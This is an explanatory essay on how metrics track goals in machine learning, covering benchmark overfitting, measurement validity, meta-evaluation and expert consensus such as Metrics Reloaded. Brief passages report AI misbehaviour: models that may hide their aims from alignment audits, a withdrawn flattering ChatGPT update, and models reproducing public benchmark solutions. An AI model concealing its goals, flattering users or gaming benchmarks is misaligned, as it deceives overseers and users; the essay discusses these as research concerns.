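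Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. This is mildly reassuring, but they doubt that the errors are independent of quality, and future reward models may behave differently. Together with Gao and colleagues' results, the finding suggests that the danger in these systems comes less from rare extreme scores than from errors that grow as the answers become more unusual.

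### Why shared benchmarks have worked

Machine learning researchers have competed over benchmark scores for decades, and the field has advanced quickly, which suggests that optimising a proxy is not usually self-defeating. The statistician David Donoho thinks these competitions are a large part of the reason for that speed. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he points to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and setting challenges with a public dataset, an agreed metric and a leaderboard. Where all three are routine, a researcher can reproduce another team's result within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves.

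He argues that fields with only two of these practices progress noticeably more slowly, and that challenges had brought large gains in face, fingerprint and speech recognition before today's neural networks. He suggests that other methods could have produced similar advances with the same investment. That is hard to test, and he acknowledges that computing power and spending grew enormously over the same period. But a simple shared metric clearly has one advantage over a better private one, because it lets strangers build on each other's work.

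People usually worry that researchers in such competitions will keep reusing the same test questions, keep whatever scores best, and end up with systems that do well only on those questions. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this for two well-known image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures to collect new test images from the same sources, and used them to test models from about a decade of research.

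Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Later models' advantage grew on the new images, whereas it should have shrunk if they had merely adapted to the old ones. AlexNet, which started the boom in neural networks in 2012, scored 56.5 per cent on the old ImageNet images and 44.0 on the new ones. The best model on the old images scored 82.9 per cent on those and 72.2 on the new ones, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2.

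Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, because they could recover almost the original scores by including only the easiest ones. The exact score therefore depended on small details of how people had chosen the images, but the improvement from one model to the next was real.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their score on one part of the test set, while a hidden part decides the winner. The public and hidden scores were usually close, even in competitions with up to 35,000 entries. Among the top tenth of entries in the biggest accuracy competitions, public scores were higher than hidden scores by about one percentage point at most. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of the site, also found that the two scores generally move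 together, though with considerable variation.

The best-of-100 formula helps explain this. On 10,000 test images, chance moves the score of a model with 80 per cent accuracy by about 0.4 points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, chance accounts for less than 1 per cent of the winner's apparent lead over the average. With 100 images, chance moves the score by 4 points and accounts for 39 per cent of the lead. In the Kaggle study, five accuracy competitions had unusually large gaps. Three of them had a public or hidden test set of at most 209 examples, another had data from only seven people, and the last had not split its data properly at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

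They compared scores rather than ranks because ranks can change a lot when many entries are nearly tied. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which methods are better overall even when it doesn't reliably identify the best entry.

### Why rankings may be less stable now

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Kaggle study, sets out the standard complaints about benchmarks in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay with the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts these complaints but argues that benchmarks worked anyway because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, and trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order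 as they had on ImageNet.

Hardt thinks language models have weakened this stability. Every ImageNet competitor could train on the same images, but language models learn from huge collections of web text, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembled the test. A worse model may rank higher because it trained on more material like the test. He recommends giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested a version of this that needs no extra training data. Models ranked differently on two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K and MathQA, but the rankings became much more similar after each model had adapted to the task.

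When a leaderboard combines many tasks, adding weak models can also change which model leads. Suppose models are ranked by their average place on three tasks, and model B leads model A by 1.33 to 1.67 because it beats A on two of them. Then two weaker models join. Both lose to A on every task, but they beat B on the one task where B does poorly. B drops from second to fourth on that task, its average becomes 2, and A takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way, and that rankings are more sensitive to irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied.

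All these studies compare a metric with itself on other data, so they can't show whether it was the right metric. Recht and colleagues' new images tested accuracy at naming objects, as the old ones had. Speech recognisers might well keep the same order by word error rate on new recordings, but we wouldn't learn from this that viewers hate delayed captions. New SWE-bench problems with the same kind of tests could confirm a ranking without showing which patches a maintainer would accept. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best previous score as the main way researchers now justify a new algorithm, so ranking algorithms on the wrong quality is a serious mistake even when the ranking is stable.

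### Is a bad metric worse than none?

Some fields have no shared metric yet, and their researchers disagree about whether to adopt one. One example is alignment auditing, which means investigating an AI model for hidden goals or bad behaviour. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a research website, Marks (2025) complained that his field can't tell which projects are working, that new researchers don't know what to do, and that a few prominent people decide what counts as progress. He proposed that researchers build tools for AI agents that carry out audits, and judge each tool by how much it raises the agents' success rate on standard test cases.

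Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He argued that the greatest advances change which questions people ask, so nobody could have specified in advance the problems that Darwin's theory would solve. He also argued that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people, and that young researchers should learn to judge research quality for themselves.

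Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than no metrics, and said he wasn't calling for metrics in general. He thinks this one could become good with enough work. He also pointed out that researchers who design language models have a trusted metric, how well a model predicts text, and in practice don't spend their time finding tricks to inflate it. So the disagreement is mainly about whether anyone in a field this young can define a good metric yet.

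Their shared claim is too strong as a general rule. In the best-of-100 example, a score that is half error achieves about 70 per cent of the possible gain. But that example compares the score with picking at random, whereas Ngo compares it with the judgement of good researchers, which may well be better than a poor metric. He also worries about what a metric leaves out, and the recommendation platform example shows that optimising an incomplete metric can end in a loss.

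Ryan Greenblatt liked the proposal but raised a more specific concern. Simple tests of behaviour often expose current models' aims because the models are bad at hiding them, but he doesn't expect such tests to work on the systems that worry him most. Tools that score well on today's test cases could then fail on those systems, which would be an extremal failure. Marks acknowledged that his team had only one high-quality test case for open-ended audits, which had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build, and that they had used it both to develop and to evaluate their agents.

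He suggested adding real failures to the test cases, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, to see whether an agent would have found them. This would check the metric against real failures, but only ones that people have already noticed.

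## How can you tell whether a metric tracks a goal?

A metric can rank systems in the same order on every new dataset and still measure the wrong thing, so developers also need to check it against the goal. Social scientists have a similar problem when they study things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or media bias, and have developed procedures called measurement theory. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should borrow these procedures, because qualities such as reasoning are just as abstract and disputed.

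### From a goal to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. For the captioning app, it might work like this:

1. Define the concept. "Following a conversation" could mean getting the gist, knowing who said what, or being able to reply before the subject changes. The developers might settle on being able to answer a colleague's question correctly within ten seconds.
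2. Turn the definition into a measure. They write the questions, decide who will mark the answers, and use the share of correct and timely answers as the score.
3. Apply the measure to a sample of conversations.
4. Test whether the scores mean what the developers intended, and return to an earlier step if they don't.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, define stereotypes only in general terms. The paid online workers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding, and they may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, in which case the scores mix different concepts.

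Defining the concept separately also lets more people take part. A deaf user may have firm views on whether captions should show who is speaking, but would struggle to find that decision in scoring code.

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, extend the framework, because a good definition isn't enough if developers apply it to the wrong cases. They write every measurement in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". In their example, the makers of an imaginary search chatbot want to know how often its answers contain stereotypes in ordinary use. If they sample conversations in which testers tried to provoke bad answers, they will greatly overestimate the problem. The captioning developers could make the opposite mistake by testing only in quiet rooms.

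The template helps people state precisely what they are measuring, but Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that it can't determine what is worth measuring or what to do with the result.

### Reliability and validity

The first test in *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) is reliability, which means that a measure gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Many American school districts have scored teachers by the change in their pupils' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

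A reliable metric can still be invalid. Word error rate, for example, is perfectly repeatable but ignores delay. Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish seven kinds of validity, each of which suggests a question for developers:

| Kind of validity | Question to ask | Possible warning sign in the captioning app |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Captions that nobody can read get a high score |
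| Content | Does the metric cover all the important parts of the concept, and nothing else? | Delay has no effect on the score |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same concept? | Scores don't match the results of comprehension tests |
| Discriminant | Does it partly measure something else? | Scores mainly reflect how much users already knew about the topic |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes that it doesn't include? | Users of high-scoring versions ask colleagues to repeat themselves just as often |
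| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what people already know about the concept? | Scores are just as high in a noisy restaurant |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Employers cite them to stop paying human captioners |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a developer can't just tick off the seven questions. One of their examples shows why it helps to ask several. American health systems use models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex conditions. Many of these models use each patient's predicted care costs as a measure of need. But patients who have trouble getting care cost less, however ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy.

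A developer who checked only whether the model predicted costs accurately could have missed this problem. Researchers found it by comparing the predictions with patients' health, which the model didn't include.

Agreement with other metrics can also be misleading, because the metrics may share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, counts new arrests as new crimes. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, even though some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest. Two caption metrics that only compare texts could likewise agree perfectly, though neither measures delay.

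Benchmark designers often skip such checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024.

| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
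| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues also describe how convenient test questions can mislead. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

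These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review's standard was also lenient, since it checked only whether papers gave any evidence of validity.

### Comparing a metric with human judgement

Researchers often test a metric by comparing its scores with trusted human judgements or real outcomes, a process called meta-evaluation. To compare a metric with human judgements, they run several systems on the same inputs, ask people to judge the outputs, score those outputs with the metric, and calculate how well the two sets of results agree.

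Suppose viewers rate four captioning apps from 1 to 7, and the developers also calculate each app's word error rate.

| App | Average viewer rating | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 12% |
| B | 4.9 | 9% |
| C | 4.1 | 15% |
| D | 4.0 | 14% |

Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. To calculate it, we take every possible pair of apps and check whether viewers and the metric prefer the same one:

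tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Four apps make six pairs. Viewers preferred A to B, but B has the lower error rate, so the two rankings disagree on that pair. They also disagree on C and D. They agree on the other four pairs, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings would give 1 and opposite rankings −1. If there are no ties, the metric ranks the viewers' favourite higher in (1 + tau)/2 of the pairs, which here is two-thirds.

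Tau doesn't measure how much better one app is than another, a weakness that *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) discusses for machine translation. Viewers rated C and D almost equally, so ranking them in the wrong order hardly matters, but it lowers tau by as much as the more serious mistake about A and B.

A tau from so few systems is also weak evidence. Four apps can appear in 24 different orders, and nine of those would give a tau of at least 0.33, so a metric that ranked the apps at random would score that high more than a third of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared only three models for each of these two West African languages. For Fongbe, three automatic metrics ranked the models exactly as people did, but a random ranking would do that one time in six. For Hausa, the metrics ranked Claude first, while people preferred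 GPT-4o. We can't conclude much about the metrics in general from three models, but a team that used these scores to choose a Hausa translator would have missed the one people preferred.

Developers should also test a metric on the kind of decision they will use it for. *DiffScore* (2026) reports how well metrics ranked individual translations in a 2019 dataset covering seven languages. BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one, had an average tau of 0.22. Ignoring ties, this means it gave the better translation a higher score in about 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, had an average tau of 0.34, or about 67 per cent of pairs. Either metric might still rank whole translation systems well, because some of its errors cancel out over thousands of sentences.

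The result may not carry over to another setting either. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU agreed moderately with human judgements of translations from Esperanto into Spanish, but its agreement was close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) finds that studies of text metrics have often reported inconsistent or no correlation with human judgement. Wallach and colleagues recommend rechecking a metric's validity whenever people use it in a new context.

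### When the human judgements are uncertain

Meta-evaluation treats human judgements as the standard, but people disagree, and a metric can't consistently match a human ranking that changes from one panel to the next. If only five viewers rated each of our apps, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly as in the Gallaudet caption study, B and C would swap places by chance about one time in five. With 100 viewers per app, B and C would almost never swap, but C and D still would about a third of the time.

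More raters reduce this noise, but they don't resolve real differences in what people need. For instance, deaf viewers and hard-of-hearing viewers differed over delay, so a precise average across both groups can fail to represent either one.

A metric can also stop tracking a goal when the systems it measures change. The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tuned on older models scored newer ones far too highly. New systems can make mistakes that the older ones never made, so a past correlation may not hold. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same questions about reliability and validity to language models used as judges.

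In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) propose using human judgements to correct the metric in every new comparison. Suppose people rate an old and a new version of the app on 100 randomly chosen clips, and prefer the new one by 0.3 points on average. An automatic metric on the same scale puts the new version's lead on those clips at 0.5 points, which is 0.2 too high. The metric also scores 10,000 other clips, on which the new version leads by 0.45 points. Subtracting the 0.2-point error gives a corrected lead of 0.25 points.

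The full method also adjusts how much weight to put on the metric, so that a poor one has little influence. When the metric has scored far more outputs than people have, the share of human ratings it saves is roughly

saving = (correlation between human and metric differences)²

Each difference is between two systems' scores on the same input. Squaring the correlation gives the approximate share of ratings saved, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of ratings needed by about 25 per cent, and 0.7 by about 49 per cent. Even a metric that is consistently wrong can help, because the square of a negative correlation is positive. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested their approach on six translation datasets.

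This works well when systems change, because people always judge some of the current outputs. It takes more work than relying on the metric alone, though, and it can't correct the raters' own mistakes. If people rate flattering answers too highly, the corrected score will also be too high.

### A choice between two medical models

People who agree on the facts may still need different metrics because they weigh errors differently. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and two models each classify every patient as ill or not ill. Model A finds more of the ill patients than Model B but also raises more false alarms.

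| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found (true positives) | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 100 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 96% |
| Net benefit if people would act at a 5% risk | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Net benefit if people would act at a 20% risk | 0.015 | 0.025 |

B is more accurate, but accuracy weighs both kinds of error equally. Net benefit, a measure from medical research, lets people decide how to weigh them:

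net benefit = true positives per patient − false positives per patient × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the lowest risk of illness at which a patient and doctor would act. Someone who would act at a 5 per cent risk accepts 19 false alarms for every ill patient found, so each false alarm counts for 1/19 as much as finding an ill patient. A therefore scores 0.040 − 0.100/19, or about 0.035, which is as good as finding 35 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. At a threshold of 20 per cent, people accept only four false alarms per ill patient found, and B scores higher.

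Model A finds ten more ill patients than model B but raises 80 more false alarms. It is therefore better for anyone who would accept more than eight false alarms to find one more ill patient, which means a threshold below about 11 per cent. Accuracy always ranks two models in the same order as net benefit at a threshold of 50 per cent, so it would suit people who act only when illness is more likely than not.

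The right threshold depends on what acting involves. Patients may want a harmless blood test even when their risk is very low, but they would probably want more certainty before a dangerous operation. Patients also differ, so developers could report net benefit for a range of thresholds instead of choosing one for everyone. Researchers have developed methods, called metric elicitation, to work out such preferences from people's choices. If the models gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, the developers would also have to recount the errors at each threshold.

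### Three proposals from Thomas and Uminsky

The tests so far help people choose a metric, but they don't stop it from going wrong once people rely on it. To address this, Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, propose using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people affected. They call this framework evidence-based, but most of their evidence shows metrics failing, and much less shows that the remedies work.

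Thomas and Uminsky argue for using several metrics because people find it harder to game many at once. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses only on the hours lawyers billed and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. Thomas and Uminsky don't report whether the lawyers' work improved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives some support for using several metrics, since it shows how much harm can come from leaving something out. But extra metrics only help if they cover what was missing, and someone has to collect them all and decide what to do when they conflict.

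Thomas and Uminsky cite the data scientist Chris Wiggins on qualitative accounts. He argues that developers can't know in advance everything users will experience, so they can't know which metrics would capture it. Thomas and Uminsky also describe how some hospitals responded to the English health service's targets for emergency waiting times by keeping patients waiting in ambulances or cancelling operations to free up staff. Official figures showed 90 per cent of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been.

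The survey results are still numbers, but they show the value of asking the people a metric describes. The update that made ChatGPT flatter users is better evidence that qualitative accounts are useful, because some expert testers noticed something was off when the metrics looked good. We can't learn from one case how often testers raise false alarms. Interviews and expert reviews also take time, and a company needs to decide beforehand when a worrying comment is enough to stop a release.

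Thomas and Uminsky want the people most affected to help develop metrics from the start. They cite published methods for consulting under-represented groups, but no comparison of metrics developed with and without such help. Wallach and colleagues plausibly suggest, for example, that disabled people might notice if a measure of demeaning language left out the habit of calling them "inspirational". Consultation also means paying participants, taking up their time and settling disagreements. Some groups settle these through a Delphi process, which uses repeated questionnaires.

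### Manheim's design advice

David Manheim, who helped to classify the four kinds of Goodhart failure, offers more detailed advice in *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023). He recommends that designers first agree on a coherent goal and work out what causes it. If pupils who ask questions learn more, for instance, a teacher might start giving marks for asking questions, and get a lot of pointless ones. He then suggests several ways to make a metric harder to exploit, each with a price:

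| Advice | How it could help | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine how people would game the metric before adopting it | Designers can fix weaknesses early | Too many extra rules can dictate how people work |
| Use several measures | People can't neglect everything outside one measure | Tricks such as cheating in exams may work on all of them |
| Keep the metric secret | People can't aim at what they don't know | They get less feedback, and may work it out eventually |
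| Choose the metric after the work is done | Designers can discard measures that people gamed | It looks unfair and can hide favouritism |
| Randomise the measures or their weights | Gaming any one measure pays less | Luck affects the results |
| Include human judgement | Judges can notice sloppy work that a formula rewards | It takes time and encourages flattery |
| Set a target instead of rewarding ever-higher scores | People have less reason to go to extremes | They may stop improving once they reach it |
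| Review the metric on fixed dates | Designers can catch drift before it gets worse | Someone has to keep collecting the evidence |

Manheim supports this advice mostly with reasoning and examples, so we don't know how well each item works in general. AI benchmarks offer some evidence about secrecy. Kaggle's hidden test sets reveal over-tuning, while SWE-bench Verified's solutions were public and models could reproduce some of them.

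But Manheim says secrecy works only when people understand the goal. Some of SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests rejected good patches over details the task never mentioned. Organisers can avoid this by publishing the requirements and hiding only the test cases. They also need to replace those cases regularly, since Manheim expects secrecy to wear off as people see the results.

To see how randomisation could help, suppose a leaderboard has four possible measures. A company can spend a month on a trick that raises one of them by 8 points, or on a real improvement that raises all four by 3. The trick adds more to its score if the company knows which measure will count. But if the organisers pick one at random afterwards, the trick adds only 2 points on average, while the real improvement still adds 3.

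Averaging all four measures would give the same expected rewards without the luck. Randomisation therefore makes most sense when the organisers can't afford to collect every measure, for example because each one needs a panel of human raters. A company that loses because of the draw may consider the result unfair, even if it knew the rules beforehand.

The reward-model experiments give some support to the advice to set a target, because too much optimisation made chatbots' answers worse. But it is hard to know where to stop, and people may treat a limit as something to aim for. Manheim cites a safety rule that capped the working hours of airline crews. Once airlines had to record those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, which may have left some crews more overworked than before.

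## How do experts agree on metrics?

A whole field can try to choose its metrics together, instead of leaving each team to choose and test its own. Researchers in biomedical image analysis, who build programs that find or outline things such as tumours and cells, had good reason to try this, because competitions in their field had used 97 different metrics over about 15 years. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) also analysed 138 competitions held between 2018 and 2022, whose organisers had been asked to justify their metrics. In 24 per cent of the competitions, the organisers based their choice on common practice. The organisers of three competitions had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric in their rankings.

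### The Delphi process

To agree on something better, the researchers used a Delphi process, which medical researchers often use to write guidelines when evidence is limited, conflicting or missing. It usually works like this:

1. Organisers choose a panel of experts and write a questionnaire.
2. Each expert answers it separately.
3. The organisers summarise the answers and send the summary to the panel.
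4. The experts answer a revised questionnaire and may change their minds.
5. The organisers repeat this until enough of the panel agrees, or until further rounds stop helping.

Suppose ten experts vote on whether a caption metric should count delay, and the process requires more than 75 per cent agreement. In the first round, six say yes. The summary of that round includes a comment from a deaf panellist that an eight-second lag makes it impossible to reply in time, and in the next round nine say yes. The final vote doesn't show whether the comment convinced the three who switched or whether they didn't want to be in the minority.

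### How Metrics Reloaded was agreed

The largest effort of this kind in biomedical imaging is *Metrics Reloaded*, a guide to choosing metrics (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022). The organisers began with a panel of 30 experts from three groups working on competitions and evaluation in medical imaging, then gradually added people to cover more fields. The final panel had 73 researchers from 65 institutions in 18 countries. Of the researchers, 66 per cent had a technical background, 24 per cent a mixed one, 7 per cent a clinical one and 3 per cent a biological one.

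A core team wrote nine surveys, which the rest of the panel answered. The panel also met in five workshops, so members could argue with each other directly.

| Date | Main step |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | The first workshop discusses the scope, and surveys then collect terms, candidate metrics and relevant features of imaging tasks |
| June 2021 | The panel forms five expert groups: three for different kinds of task, one for biomedical needs and one for shared problems |
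| October 2021 | Group leaders discuss their first results with the core team |
| January 2022 | The core team presents a combined set of decision trees |
| March 2022 | The panel discusses a full draft after members have tested the trees |
| June and July 2022 | Anyone can comment through a public survey |
| After the survey | The panel votes on the final version |

The public survey drew 186 responses, 58 of them detailed. The organisers invited seven people who had given substantial feedback to join the panel. Outsiders also changed the content, and the most prominent addition was expected cost, a metric from speech recognition research that lets users decide how serious each kind of mistake is.

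The final vote covered ten parts of the guide, each of which needed more than 75 per cent agreement. Nine passed in the first round, with at most 7 per cent of the panel against. The tenth, on calibration, needed two rounds of revisions, after which one member still disagreed.

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that 80 per cent of the patients it gives an 80 per cent risk turn out to be ill. The panel originally left calibration out, but added it because of public demand. Some members then questioned whether metrics that measure only calibration were useful at all, since a calibrated model may still give little information about an individual patient.

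For example, suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill. One model gives everyone a 10 per cent risk. Another gives 50 patients an 18 per cent risk and the other 50 a 2 per cent risk. Nine patients in the first group are ill, and one in the second. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a doctor decide whom to examine first. The critics preferred measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. Lower scores are better, and the first model scores 0.090 while the second scores 0.084.

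The panel avoided some other disagreements by deciding not to cover how to create and use reference data when experts disagree about what an image shows.

### Two problems with the Dice score

Knowledge of how metrics fail was scattered, so Reinke and colleagues collected it in a sister project. They report a panel of 62 experts, although their breakdown of its members adds up to 70. In four surveys, the experts described what causes metrics to mislead, gave concrete examples, and advised on which examples to include and how to classify them. Reinke and colleagues also asked for suggestions on social media.

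The panel identified 37 sources of problems and sorted them into three groups: treating the task as the wrong kind of problem, choosing an unsuitable metric, and applying a suitable metric badly. The researchers then searched online for the individual problems and found about 71 per cent of them in papers or on websites. They checked only the first three pages of results, but the search suggests that the panel gathered knowledge that a researcher working alone could easily have missed.

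Many of the problems affect the Dice score, the most common metric for programs that outline structures in medical images. It compares the pixels that the program marked with those that an expert marked:

Dice = 2 × pixels marked by both / (pixels marked by the program + pixels marked by the expert)

A perfect match scores 1, and no overlap scores 0. The effect of a single wrong pixel depends heavily on the size of the structure:

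| Structure | Size in pixels | Dice if the program misses one pixel | Dice if it adds one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny tumour | 4 | 0.857 | 0.889 |
| Small tumour | 50 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Large organ | 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |

Missing one pixel lowers the score more than 2,800 times as much for the tiny tumour as for the organ. That may be reasonable, since the program has missed a quarter of the tumour. But two experts could easily differ by a pixel when they outline something so small, so the score can partly depend on which expert drew the outline.

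Dice can also favour a program that misses entire tumours. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and two of 10 pixels each. Program A outlines the large tumour perfectly but misses both small ones. Program B finds all three, and its only error is leaving out 150 pixels of the large one. A scores 2,000/2,020, or 0.99, and B scores 1,740/1,890, or 0.92. A doctor who needs to know whether the cancer has spread would presumably prefer B. The mistake here is to treat finding tumours as a task of marking pixels.

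### From a task to a set of metrics

Metrics Reloaded tries to prevent such mistakes by asking about the task before it recommends anything. The answers make up a "problem fingerprint". They cover the kind of problem, what the user cares about, the structures in the images, the data and the program's output. Decision trees then lead from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. Two tasks might work out like this:

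| Question | Outlining a liver for radiotherapy | Finding small lesions in brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| What does the program have to do? | Mark every pixel of one organ | Find each lesion |
| Do exact edges matter? | Yes | No |
| Are the structures small compared with the pixels? | No | Yes |
| Should the metric allow for slightly inaccurate expert outlines? | Yes | Not relevant, since outlines don't matter |
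| Does the program say how confident it is in each finding? | Not needed | Yes |
| Recommended metrics | Dice or a close relative, plus normalised surface distance | An F score, plus average precision or an FROC score |

Normalised surface distance measures how much of the program's outline lies within a chosen distance of the expert's. If the chosen distance is two pixels, a one-pixel disagreement does not lower the score. It complements Dice, which can give the same score to two outlines with very different edges.

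For the lesions, the user must first decide how closely a finding must match a real lesion to count, and what to do when two findings match the same lesion. The F score then combines the share of lesions found with the share of findings that were correct, but it depends on the confidence threshold for reporting a lesion. The other two metrics, the FROC score and average precision, cover a range of thresholds. FROC scores are easier to interpret, while average precision is more standardised.

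The guide nearly always recommends several metrics, because each one misses something. It also advises researchers to choose them before considering how the program works. Many developers train a model with a loss based on Dice, but that isn't a reason to evaluate it with Dice. Maier-Hein and colleagues want researchers to choose the metric based on the medical need. That metric can then guide the choice of loss.

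All this is complicated, so the team built an online tool that shows only the relevant questions. According to *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, a later article from the project, the guide also has shortcuts for 21 common tasks. The article adds that clinicians often prefer simpler metrics. For a liver, they may need only the total volume. Users can add such measures to the recommended set.

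### A standards committee: IEEE 7010

Experts can also agree on metrics through a standards body. The IEEE, a large engineering association, published IEEE 7010-2020, a standard for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. One of 15 working groups that grew out of its initiative on AI ethics developed the standard. *A call for a critical look at the metrics for success* (Rakova, 2020) describes the initiative as a community of experts doing collaborative, crowd-sourced work.

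Musikanski, Havens and colleagues (2020) introduce IEEE 7010 as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical effects of AI. Laura Musikanski and John Havens had also introduced the project in 2018. Musikanski was at the Happiness Alliance and Havens worked for the IEEE's ethics initiative, so the effort included people from outside engineering. According to the IEEE (2020), the standard draws on established well-being indices and on consultation with stakeholders. This description is a weaker basis for judging the agreement than the vote counts that Metrics Reloaded published, because "consultation" can mean anything from a few comments to a real say in the result.

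The standard recommends a well-being impact assessment. Developers identify the intended and unintended users and effects of a system, then collect objective data and people's own reports about their lives. For the captioning app, they might ask deaf users whether they feel more included at work, and check whether human captioners have lost income. The results are supposed to help developers improve the product and manage its risks.

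A drafting history in GlobalSpec's *P7010/D4, Jan 2020* (2020) suggests that the project became less ambitious. In October 2019 the draft was called a "Standard for Well-being Metrics", but by January 2020 it had become a "Recommended Practice" for assessing impact. The IEEE uses recommended practices to give advice and full standards to set requirements. Advice seems sensible for a concept as broad as well-being, but it is also easier to ignore.

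There is little public evidence that companies use it. The IEEE offers the document through a free-access programme, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it, but a listing only helps people find it. In June 2020, Rakova hoped that developers would apply it to real systems and share what they learned. That same year, Stray knew of no published example of the before-and-after comparison it proposes.

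### Have researchers changed their metrics?

There is more evidence about Metrics Reloaded, but most of it shows what researchers report today rather than what the guide changed. The guide's preprint appeared in 2022 and the journal version in January 2024. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the guide, provide a rough baseline in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, using papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. Among 221 papers on outlining structures, 95 per cent used Dice, and only 10 per cent tested whether their improvements were statistically significant.

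The typical improvement was 0.01 on the Dice score, and the typical test set had 62 images. If every tumour were as small as the four-pixel one above, missing one pixel in each of five images would change the average by that much. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that in 53 per cent of these papers, there was more than a 5 per cent chance that the supposedly better method was no better than the runner-up.

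*Metrics or Mirage?* (Urooj, Ul Abdien and Madan, 2026) audited 27 papers from 2015 to 2026 on programs that outline polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. All 27 reported Dice. Only two reported recall, the share of polyp pixels that the program found, and only two reported HD95, the largest gap between the program's outline and the expert's after excluding the top 5% of gaps. One paper tested for statistical significance.

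In one example, a program scored 0.75 on Dice but missed about 36 per cent of the polyp and had an HD95 of 118 pixels. When five models were retested, which one performed best depended on the metric.

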